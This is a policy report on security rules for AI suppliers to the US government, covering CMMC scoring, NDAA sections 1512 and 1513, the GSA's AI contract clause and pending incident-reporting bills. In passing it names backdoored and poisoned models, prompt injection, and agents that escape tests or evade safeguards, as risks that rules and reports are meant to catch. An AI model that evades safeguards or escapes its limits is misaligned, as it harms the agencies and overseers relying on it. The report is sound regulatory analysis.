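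Small suppliers gave comparable accounts. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reported that some had told Reuters that costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit had made them reconsider whether to do defence work. At the November hearing, the head of SmartCert, a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults.

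### Working out a score

Under the Pentagon's scoring rule for Level 2 assessments, a company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails to meet. The larger deductions apply where a failure would leave the network or its data most exposed.

Of the 110 requirements, 44 can each lower a company's score by five points, 14 by three and 51 by one. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessor needs the plan before scoring can start. A company that met none of the scored requirements would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points, for a score of 110 − 313 = −203.

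The score is therefore a poor guide to the share of requirements a company meets. A company that fails 20 of the five-point requirements and 12 of the one-point ones loses 112 points and scores −2, although it meets 78 of the 110 requirements, or 71 per cent.

A company can also receive a conditional Level 2 status with 88 points, provided it fixes the remaining faults within 180 days. With a narrow exception for encryption, it can postpone fixing only one-point faults. A company with 105 points may therefore have to wait for a contract because of a single five-point fault, even though a company with 22 one-point faults can win one with a score of 88.

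### What happens when a score is false

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

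The Justice Department brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A whistleblower can start such a case and receive part of the settlement, as one did in the MORSECORP case. In June 2026 another contractor, Logzone, settled for roughly $500,000. Washington Technology reported that Logzone had submitted a nearly perfect score, which a Pentagon audit found to be wildly inaccurate.

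The risk of a case like this gives companies a reason to score themselves honestly. But the law works only after someone notices a false score, which in these two cases took a whistleblower and a government audit. By then, a spy could have been reading the company's files for years. A company can also overrate itself by honest mistake without breaking the law, because the act covers only knowing or reckless falsehoods.

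Government staff still inspect some companies themselves. In the most thorough inspections, which the Pentagon calls High assessments, they check the company against NIST's published procedures. While private assessments are on hold, these inspections and the False Claims Act are the main outside checks on a company's self-reported score.

### What the score leaves out of an AI system

A developer could earn all 110 points on an SP 800-171 assessment and still deliver a model with a backdoor. The requirements protect the confidentiality of controlled unclassified information (CUI) on the company's systems. They don't require the developer to test how a model behaves, trace the web pages in its training data or measure how often hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

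The score can also leave out the systems that hold the model's weights. An assessment covers the systems that handle the government's information, and a company may keep these separate to save money. If a developer stores its military customers' files on a small, well-guarded system separate from its training cluster, the score describes only the small system. Access controls and monitoring would make the weights harder to steal, but only if the developer applies them to the systems where the weights are stored.

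Pentagon officials have noticed a similar omission in manufacturing. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, complained in September 2026 that CMMC contained nothing about making a production line resilient. "It's all about … data, right?" she said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Like a factory, an AI system can fail or be sabotaged without leaking any controlled documents.

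Level 3 comes closest to addressing theft by foreign intelligence services, the attackers that RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop. But it is also designed to protect CUI, so it would not automatically cover a general model's weights. Under the pause, the Pentagon cannot require Level 3 assessments.

### What section 1513 would add

Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which is enacted law, is the part of the act that deals most directly with this gap, because its coverage is based on the AI system instead of the government's documents. "Covered" technology means an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with all the components involved in its development and deployment, even if no CUI has touched them. According to the text in AGORA, these components include the weights, the training data, and details of the methods and algorithms behind the system. Engineers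 know some of those details from memory, so protecting the details may require rules for staff as well as for servers.

The requirements apply to any company with "a contract or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host the technology, so they cover cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as developers. "Other agreement" seems broad enough to include the other transaction agreements the Pentagon used for its frontier AI awards, although officials would still have to write the requirements into each one.

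The section is harder to apply to open-weight models. A start-up might fine-tune a model that another company has published and sell it to the Pentagon. The original training data counts as covered technology, but the company that collected it may have no agreement with the Pentagon and so no duty under the section. Either the start-up would have to answer for data it has never seen, or the Pentagon would have to accept that nobody answers for that data and test the finished model more carefully.

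#### The framework

The Pentagon must first write a security framework that covers insider threats, poisoning, tampering, theft, staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must also evaluate commercial products that monitor AI systems. The rules get stricter with the harm that theft or tampering would do, so a model that sorts invoices should need less protection than one that helps plan operations.

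The law requires the framework to build on NIST's publications and on CMMC where feasible, which should save companies from answering the same questions twice. But this also makes the framework depend on CMMC while the Pentagon is rewriting it. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* reported that the July 2026 suspension put pending and future CMMC milestones "in abeyance until further notice".

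Congress was most demanding about the most capable AI systems. The framework must prioritise those that would most interest hackers, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems. These are the government systems that handle intelligence work, command forces, form part of weapons or hold classified information. If the Pentagon applies the provision as written, a frontier developer could have to protect an unclassified commercial model almost as strictly as the government protects a classified network. Congress also wanted the extra requirements, where feasible, to suit Pentagon software in general, with special components for highly capable AI.

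Self-assessment would be a weak check on requirements of this kind. Despite the pause, programme managers may still require additional protections consistent with law and regulation, so the Pentagon could write stricter terms into an AI contract without first reviving Level 3.

#### The contract rules

The second task is to turn the framework into duties for companies, through DFARS or "other similar action". Each requirement should fit the company's work. A cloud provider that stores encrypted weights might need strong physical security and strict control of its administrators, but it does not control the training data. The developer would need controls on that data and on the engineers who can change the model.

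Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of these requirements against their costs, including slower AI development and deployment. It attached this instruction to the contract rules, not to the framework, and gave no formula, so officials have a good deal of discretion. Requiring two people to approve any export of the weights would probably take a developer little time. Allowing only staff with security clearances to work with the weights could slow research badly, because many AI researchers are not US citizens. The Pentagon could reasonably adopt the first rule and reject the second, but it would then need another way to deal with an insider who works for a foreign government.

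Where possible, the requirements must also let officials compare competing demands openly. This could help companies that object to a particular rule argue about its stated drawbacks instead of asking for a general exemption. The Pentagon must consult industry and academia on the framework in any case.

The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It calls for an implementation plan with milestones, funding and measures of progress, and it required a status update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence policy act, for fiscal year 2020, and took years to finalise. It reached contracts almost six years after that act became law. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in late 2031, by which time developers would have replaced their current models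 many times.

### The Pentagon's policy for its own AI

Section 1512 of the same act, also enacted, applies to the Pentagon itself and gave it 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems. The list of threats in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) is closer to the language of AI security researchers than the list in section 1513 is. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model so that the code runs when a computer loads the file.

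The policy must cover the whole life of a system and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring it. Contractors have no direct duty under the section, but the policy would probably affect them when they seek authorisation to run a system on a Pentagon network. For example, officials could refuse a model whose developer had no evidence of how it resists prompt injection, without waiting for a new DFARS clause.

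Congress also ordered a review of the Pentagon's AI security practices, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing protection and assess the AI that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also list any further legal powers or money that the Pentagon needs. This list could matter most to developers, because it might lead to a new provision in a later defence bill.

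Sections 1512 and 1513 don't require the Pentagon to publish what it sends to Congress. Committee members could therefore learn a good deal about the Pentagon's plans from the section 1512 report and the section 1513 status update while suppliers still don't know what to prepare for.

In a memo of 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. The study will examine what facilities and networks suppliers need, whether one security approval could serve several parts of the department, and whether DFARS adequately supports such purchases, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. A common approval could spare a developer from repeating the same process for each part of the department, but an assessor's mistake would then affect every part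 that relied on it.

The Pentagon could take some technical detail from NIST, which proposed "control overlays" for AI in August 2025. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue for computer systems and adapts them to a particular use. The proposals cover generative AI, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents, with a separate overlay for AI developers. The developer overlay is probably the most relevant to section 1513, since it concerns the people who build a model as well as those who use one. The overlays don't bind private companies by themselves, but a contract could require them.

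Section 6601 of the same fiscal 2026 act requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to produce AI security guidance. The NSA gathers signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It knows a great deal about how foreign intelligence services break into companies, so its guidance may be more specific than NIST's. As with the overlays, the Pentagon could enforce this guidance against a supplier only if a contract clause or regulation required compliance.

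### Speed, cost and duplication

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that prioritised speed. He wanted the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave exactly as its users intend.

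His argument has some force. A security review that takes a year can leave soldiers with a model several generations old, and an older model may be easier to hijack or less reliable. Slow reviews also tempt staff to use unapproved tools, which expose more data than an approved system with some known faults. But thirty days is little time to look for a backdoor.

The case for speed is weaker for model weights. The Pentagon can stop using a faulty model or replace it, but it cannot recover weights that a foreign intelligence service has copied. Protecting weights also depends mostly on the security of the developer's buildings, staff and networks, which change less often than its models. The Pentagon could check these before a release and then approve new versions quickly.

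Hegseth's board cannot waive section 1513, because Congress put it in a statute. Officials who prioritize speed could still delay the contract rules, which have no deadline, or use the required cost-benefit test to limit what the rules require.

Davies has a different complaint about CMMC. "Compliance doesn't equal security", she said in September, because an assessment records a company's condition at one moment while threats keep changing. She wants continuous checks. These would suit AI developers, whose models may change several times during the three years that a Level 2 result lasts. But the Pentagon would have to decide which information companies must send it and who will read it, and ending a company's periodic assessments before continuous ones exist would leave it with fewer checks.

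Other people with experience of CMMC want to keep its standards. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, argued against loosening them in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*. Private assessors asked Davies how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. They have a financial interest because they lose work during the pause, but the MORSECORP and Logzone cases suggest that the question is fair.

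According to Davies, more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's July request for comments favoured the pause and some reform. Respondents chose to reply, so the count does not measure opinion across the defence industry. In its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, even the Cyber AB, which oversees the private assessors, supports cutting "unnecessary cost, duplicative documentation, inconsistent conformity interpretations". But it defends outside assessment and describes the use of private firms as the opposite of bureaucracy.

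The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). SmartCert's head, Lyndon Lattie, told the House subcommittee that the task force had found that clearer marking of CUI was the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses said inconsistent marking leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive.

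Better marking would also help AI developers, particularly those that receive thousands of military files for fine-tuning. If officials mark everything, the developer has to treat the entire collection and its storage as controlled. Marking only the sensitive files would let the developer leave them out of the training data or train on them in a separate, better-protected system.

A certification cost of $593,800 is minor for OpenAI or Google but serious for a start-up. The large companies would object more strongly to rules that delay a release or restrict which employees may work on it. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement committed about $2 million at signing, and a small firm with the same commitment would spend almost 30 per cent of it on certification. Uniform rules could therefore leave the Pentagon with fewer and larger AI suppliers, while exempting small firms would give a foreign intelligence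 service an easier target. The tailoring in section 1513 allows a compromise. A start-up that handles only routine data would meet light requirements, and any company that holds the weights of a highly capable model would meet strict ones, whatever its size.

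## Security and data terms in civilian federal contracts

Section 1513 has not yet led to contract rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, but many civilian purchases have included a standard AI clause since 19 October 2026. The GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect the information that officials enter into a language model and the answers they get back. Earlier drafts also banned foreign components, addressed political neutrality and gave the government broad rights to use the model.

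### The White House purchasing memo

The clause builds on memo M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), as the memo is titled, lists the terms that agencies must put into AI contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to contract extensions after that date. The memo binds agencies, so a company must meet the terms only once they are in its contract.

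Contracts must permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data, or the answers the agency receives, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. They must also let the agency regularly evaluate the system on test data that the supplier cannot see. The memo encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly. It has no terms on protecting model weights or vetting the developer's staff.

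The memo does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to AI that any agency buys as a component of a national security system. The Pentagon therefore has to follow the memo when it buys AI for ordinary office work, but not when it buys a model for a classified network.

As a result, the same model can reach civilian and military users on different terms. For a classified network, the Pentagon gets only the protections that DFARS or its own negotiators put into the contract. The lack of a ban on training may do little harm there, because a closed network should keep officials' questions out of the developer's ordinary training systems. The lack of a right to regular testing is more serious, unless the Pentagon's new policy under section 1512 provides that right, because a failure on a classified network could do more damage than one in a civilian office.

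### How the clause came into force

The GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, as part of a planned update to its purchasing schedule, and gave companies two weeks to comment. On 19 March it extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from that update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A second draft followed on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August.

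On 28 September the GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, the same instrument the Pentagon used to remove outside CMMC assessments. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause remains policy until the GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent regulation. The GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. As of December 2026, the clause is in force but not yet permanent.

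The GSA clause applies to new GSA solicitations issued since 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Civilian agencies that buy AI outside the GSA still have only the OMB memo to follow. The clause may also cover some military purchases, because the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through the GSA, and the Pentagon can order from GSA schedules.

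### What suppliers have to do

The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model (LLM) is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It drops out of the contract automatically if the contractor uses a model only for its own back-office work, or if the model is incidental to the product, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). For example, the clause covers a company that sells an agency a chatbot, but normally not a consultancy that drafts its invoices with one.

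Suppliers may not use government data to train or improve any model unless the contract expressly allows it. This ban is broader than OMB's, which covers only publicly or commercially available models.

The June draft counted logs and other metadata as government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a supplier could find a fault through automated reports but be unable to use them to repair its commercial product. The final clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of a model's output. But usage records can be sensitive, since a sudden rise in questions about one company might reveal an investigation. Presumably for this reason, the clause also defines "government usage context", which includes information about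 the government's use of AI that reveals non-public activities.

Suppliers must keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, which means using software controls such as permissions and encryption to separate them even if they are on the same machines. Unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing, the data must stay on agreed premises or on services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security approval scheme for cloud services. When the contract ends, the supplier normally has to delete the data.

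The June draft also required suppliers to prevent their staff from viewing government data during normal operations. The Coalition asked whether this would prohibit human review for safety or abuse. A developer may need to read suspicious conversations to recognise a jailbreak or a distillation attack. Restricting access reduces the number of employees who could leak the data, but it may also make attacks harder to notice.

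MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes two reporting duties in the final clause. A supplier that discovers a security incident that affects the model and may affect government data must report it within 72 hours, then send daily updates until the incident is over. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having actual knowledge of it. The June draft had required notice of "any known non-adherence", which the Coalition said would include trivial paperwork lapses.

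Theft of a model's weights might not trigger the incident report, because someone who copies a general commercial model doesn't take any agency's files. Defence suppliers have separate reporting rules.

The final clause also requires notice of material changes. Under the June draft, a supplier would have had to give 30 days' written notice before a planned change such as replacing the model. It would also have had seven days to report any change it identified that weakened the model's safeguards or made its answers less reliable. Under the March draft, suppliers were to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one. Such a trial would give assessors time to check the new version before staff depend on it.

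The government may run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use at any time. The March draft allowed the government to keep its test questions and methods secret and classed them as government data. A supplier that hosts the model could see the questions on its servers, but the draft's ban on training with government data would have stopped it from using them to prepare the model.

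If a model retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system records, including an audit trail. This could help an agency discover that an agent had followed instructions hidden in an email. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the two drafts with the clause now in force. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the differences between the March and June drafts. The objections come mainly from the Coalition's comments on the June draft.

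| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Objection to the June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM will process government data, with some exceptions | "Processed" and "incidental" are too vague | The LLM must be a material feature and handle government data directly |
| Use and ownership | Government may use the system for any lawful purpose | Use only for the purposes of the contract | Government would own answers that contain a supplier's own material | Suppliers keep their models and earlier intellectual property |
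| Origin | Only American AI, with no foreign components | Maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Unclear rules for open models with foreign contributors | Preference for US systems, with an exception for fully open models |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure unbiased AI | Supplier must ensure it | No model can guarantee the truth, and neutrality is subjective | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
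| Supply chain | Main contractor answers for its AI providers | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Developers do not negotiate their standard terms | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system | No cap | Contracting officer fills in a cap | Bidders cannot judge the risk | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

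The ban on foreign components was probably the least workable term in the March draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) pointed out in its comments that even US-based companies use global cloud services and training data from abroad. Read literally, the ban could have excluded most of the products it was meant to favour.

Industry responded more favourably to the June draft. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence and the risk-based approach to foreign ownership (PSC, 2026). But Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the neutrality terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

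These commenters all have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but their point about control is sound, because a company that rents access to a model cannot retrain it. The cap on removal costs also lets bidders plan for the most they could owe, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

### A tool built on another company's model

Suppose a software firm sells an agency a tool that answers staff questions about benefit claims. The firm pays a frontier AI developer for access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The agency contracts only with the firm, known as the prime contractor, and the developer has no agreement with the government.

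The clause deals with this through flowdown, which means that the prime contractor must copy certain duties into its agreements with other companies. Claimants' files reach the developer's servers, so the developer handles government data and the firm has to pass the relevant terms down to it. In practice, the work divides as follows:

- **Training and separation:** The firm owes these duties to the agency, but only the developer can keep the files out of its training data and apart from other customers' data. It could refuse to alter its standard terms. If those terms already promise business customers the same protection, agreeing would cost it little.
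- **Incidents:** The firm must report to the agency, but the developer will be the first to know of a breach on its own servers. It could refuse to warn the firm within a fixed number of hours, which would leave the firm unable to make a timely report.
- **Model changes:** The firm must notify the agency of a change that the developer planned. A developer could refuse to disclose its release dates in advance because competitors would want to know them.
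- **Foreign influence:** The firm must investigate and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. It depends on the developer for an answer, and the developer could refuse to give one.
- **Accuracy and records:** The firm writes the tool's instructions, chooses its documents and builds its interface. The developer trains the model and decides how much of its intermediate work customers can see.

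The June draft would have allowed the firm to prove its diligence either by passing the terms down or by obtaining an attestation from the developer. The Coalition said that neither was feasible, because major developers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate and do not sign attestations for individual contracts. The draft did not require anyone to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, so a developer's refusal to disclose them would have been harmless.

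Under the final clause, the firm must make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data. It can point to attestations, FedRAMP documents or existing audits, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). These may show that a developer protects its servers well, but they don't require the developer to warn the firm before replacing a model. The firm remains responsible to the agency even though it doesn't control the model. If the developer refuses a term, the firm can look for another developer, give up the sale or accept the risk of breaching its contract.

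The Coalition suggested that the GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of models that contractors may use. This seems a better division of labour, because the GSA has more bargaining power than a small software firm and already has a direct agreement with Anthropic. However, a list would favour the developers already on it.

The duties change if the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The developer never sees the claimants' files, so the firm alone has to protect them. Nvidia had argued for this result in a comment quoted by FedScoop: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." But the contract then doesn't require the developer to check its training data for poisoning, even though any resulting backdoor would be in the weights the firm downloads.

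Foreign control is harder to deal with in this version of the case. Contractors don't have to pass those terms to developers of fully open models, who publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover developers who publish only the weights. This distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can at least search published training data for signs of tampering. But a firm that downloads weights under a public licence may have nobody to negotiate with. PSC had already called the June draft's duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

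### Security, origin, use and neutrality in one clause

The rules on separation, storage, deletion and incident reports protect agencies against theft and leaks. The training ban does too, and it also stops suppliers from profiting from public data. Change notices and government tests serve several purposes, since the government can use the same test programme to look for weak safeguards and political slant.

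The terms on American origin are partly a security measure, because a foreign government could order a supplier to hand over data or secretly alter a model, and no benchmark can show who has that power. Origin is a much weaker guide to how well a model resists attack, as CAISI's test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 showed. An American developer can also unknowingly train on poisoned web pages.

The "any lawful" licence in the March draft was mainly about control rather than security. It would have barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain its model. The term did nothing to make the model harder to steal or hijack, though supporters could argue that a tool that refuses lawful work is unreliable. The draft appeared shortly after the government's break with Anthropic over limits on military use. The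 June draft replaced the licence with one limited to the purposes of each contract.

The neutrality terms, like the Pentagon's October templates, carry out a presidential order of July 2025 against buying AI with "ideological biases or social agendas". The March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but made the duty stricter. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty, but the government can still test for ideological content, and the presidential order remains in force.

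A single clause is practical because contracting officers have one text to insert and suppliers can answer questions about data, ownership and testing together. Bias and security also overlap somewhat. An attacker who poisoned a model might want it to give slanted answers, so an agency that tests for political manipulation could find the tampering.

The case for separate clauses is stronger. Under the March draft, a developer willing to isolate an agency's data but not to permit every lawful use would have had to reject the whole clause. The terms also need different kinds of proof, since an auditor can check whether a supplier keeps two customers' files apart, but reasonable officials may disagree about whether an answer is partisan. Both drafts made suppliers liable for the cost of removing a system after a neutrality violation, but left the government with only its ordinary contract remedies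 after a data leak.

Combining the subjects in one clause may also have delayed the security terms, which took 227 days to go from first draft to effective date. Disputes over scope and ownership also slowed them, so separate clauses might not have been much faster. The GSA could use the coming rulemaking to put the data terms in a separate clause. A developer that objected to the rules on origin or ideology could then still agree to protect an agency's files.

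## Reporting incidents and insider threats

Pentagon contractors must already report certain cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. This requirement comes from DFARS 252.204-7012, the clause that also requires them to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). It covers incidents that affect a system that handles CUI, the CUI itself, or the company's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. The company must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can examine them.

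Because the duty depends mainly on where the CUI is, it can miss incidents that matter a great deal for AI:

- A thief copies the weights of a general commercial model from a training cluster that holds no CUI.
- An employee leaves the building with files on a drive. The clause covers only actions "through the use of computer networks".
- Engineers find poisoned documents in the training data, or a serious weakness that nobody has exploited yet.
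- An agent escapes from a test and attacks another company without touching any system that holds CUI.

The clause also does not apply to other transaction agreements unless the parties write it in. The Pentagon could fill these gaps without another act of Congress, because section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires an AI security framework that covers incident reporting.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

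Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) on 29 September 2026. It is a pending bill before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the published text, describes two tests that a company must meet before the duties apply:

1. It has, or is seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for an AI system or for services that use one.
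2. It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliated companies, or it uses a model from a company that did.

The second test covers a contractor that builds a military tool on someone else's model. Like a software firm under the GSA clause, the contractor would have to report on security measures that only the model's developer can see.

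The first test, a $100 million threshold, could be hard to apply because the result may depend on which contract value officials count. OpenAI's 2025 award would pass easily if they count the announced ceiling of $200 million. If they count the roughly $2 million in the contract record, OpenAI would need other contracts to reach the threshold. A start-up with a $20 million contract would fall short either way, although its model weights might be just as useful to a thief.

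The defence secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on what these companies must report. The reports would include their measures for vetting staff, countering insider threats, controlling access, securing the supply chain and preventing theft or tampering. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights and training, as well as past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt.

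Companies would submit this information with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. CMMC requires a comparable affirmation only once a year. But the bill would require companies only to describe their security, not to meet a particular standard. A developer that barely vets its staff could comply by reporting this accurately, and the Pentagon would then have to decide whether to buy from it anyway. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats.

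A company would have to report anything that presents an "acute national security risk", such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, without waiting for the next certification. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both houses.

The company would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, but according to Vincent, this period starts only when the company discovers that the issue is material. If an engineer noticed something odd in March and the company decided in May that it was material, a report filed within seven days of that decision would be on time, unless the regulations limit how long the decision can take.

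### Three other proposals

The notification system in S. 5601 grew out of Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, which is also pending. That bill would require contracts to include a duty to report seven kinds of "covered incident". New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after enactment, and officials would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days. The bill also covers any "other agreement", so it would include other transaction agreements.

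S. 4656 has no spending threshold. It applies to companies that supply a "frontier" model. The defence secretary decides which models qualify, so a secretary who disliked the duty could designate very few.

The bill gives companies 72 hours to report theft of weights, foreign attempts to gain access, supply chain compromises and poisoning, and seven days to report vulnerabilities and concerning behaviour. It sets no deadline for any other incidents on which the secretary requires timely notice. The first report has to cover only what the company knows at the time, including which parts of the system were accessed or altered and how the incident might affect military missions. The company then updates the report as it learns more.

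The House proposal began in an Armed Services subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, released on 27 May 2026. It would create a Pentagon programme to collect, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the definitions "incredibly broad". An incident would include any event in which an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs materially worse. An ordinary outage might therefore count, though it probably would not under S. 4656.

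Representative Ronny Jackson offered the mildest of the four proposals in June 2026, as an amendment to the House version of the same act. According to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Pentagon would write guidance on insider threats, assess the risk within a year and revise the guidance based on that assessment. The amendment states that no contractor would have to adopt the guidance.

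| | S. 5601 | S. 4656 | House programme | Jackson amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Pending Senate bill | Pending Senate bill | Subcommittee draft for the 2027 NDAA | Amendment offered to the House 2027 NDAA |
| Companies covered | $100 million in AI contracts, plus the research test | Suppliers of models the secretary designates | Contractors and subcontractors at any tier may report; unclear who must | Any contractor that runs or develops AI for the Pentagon and has access to sensitive systems |
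| Regular disclosure | With each bid, then every 90 days | None | None described | None |
| Fast reports | 72 hours for acute risks; seven days for material weaknesses or behaviour | 72 hours or seven days, by kind of incident | No deadline described | None |
| Congress | Told within seven days of an acute notice | Told within seven days of any initial report | Not described | One report by 1 July 2028 |
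| Protection for those who report | Not described | Procedures to protect secrets | Limited protection for good-faith reports | Not needed |

The Pentagon would learn about particular incidents under the Senate bills, and under S. 5601 it would also learn how each large supplier protects itself. The House programme is better suited to finding patterns, because soldiers, subcontractors and developers could all report. Jackson's amendment would provide companies with advice but would not show the Pentagon whether any of them had followed it.

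### What the 2027 defence act may keep

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House and Senate then had to negotiate a common text in conference, and they had not finished when Congress returned from the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named the level of defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran.

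Members were still trying to add provisions in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to include limits on chip exports. At the start of December the conference had not agreed on a final text, so none of the reporting proposals had become law.

The two Senate bills will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027 if the act passes without them. Democrats, who have promised closer oversight of Pentagon contracts, will then control both houses. S. 5601 would be fairly easy to reintroduce because it has a sponsor from each party.

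### The insider problem

On 7 October 2026, eight days after introducing his bill, Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought. He warned that a malicious employee at an AI company could reveal how the military uses a model, steal its weights or insert a backdoor. According to the news agency IANS, he did not identify a new case of espionage at any of the Pentagon's AI suppliers in the letter.

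Banks asked the Pentagon to find out from developers what counterintelligence measures they have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. He also wanted an assessment of the gaps, and a briefing for congressional staff on the main risks and which Pentagon offices are responsible for them. S. 5601 would compel companies to report much of the same information. The Pentagon can ask for it now, but a developer without a relevant contract term could decline to answer.

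His example was Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage for stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit businesses in China. Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's March 2024 indictment, he began copying files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files covered the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights.

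The case illustrates why insiders are hard to catch. Ding used his own login, and his method helped him avoid immediate detection. According to the indictment, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer in June 2022, about three years after Google hired him, so a background check in 2019 could not have found the offer.

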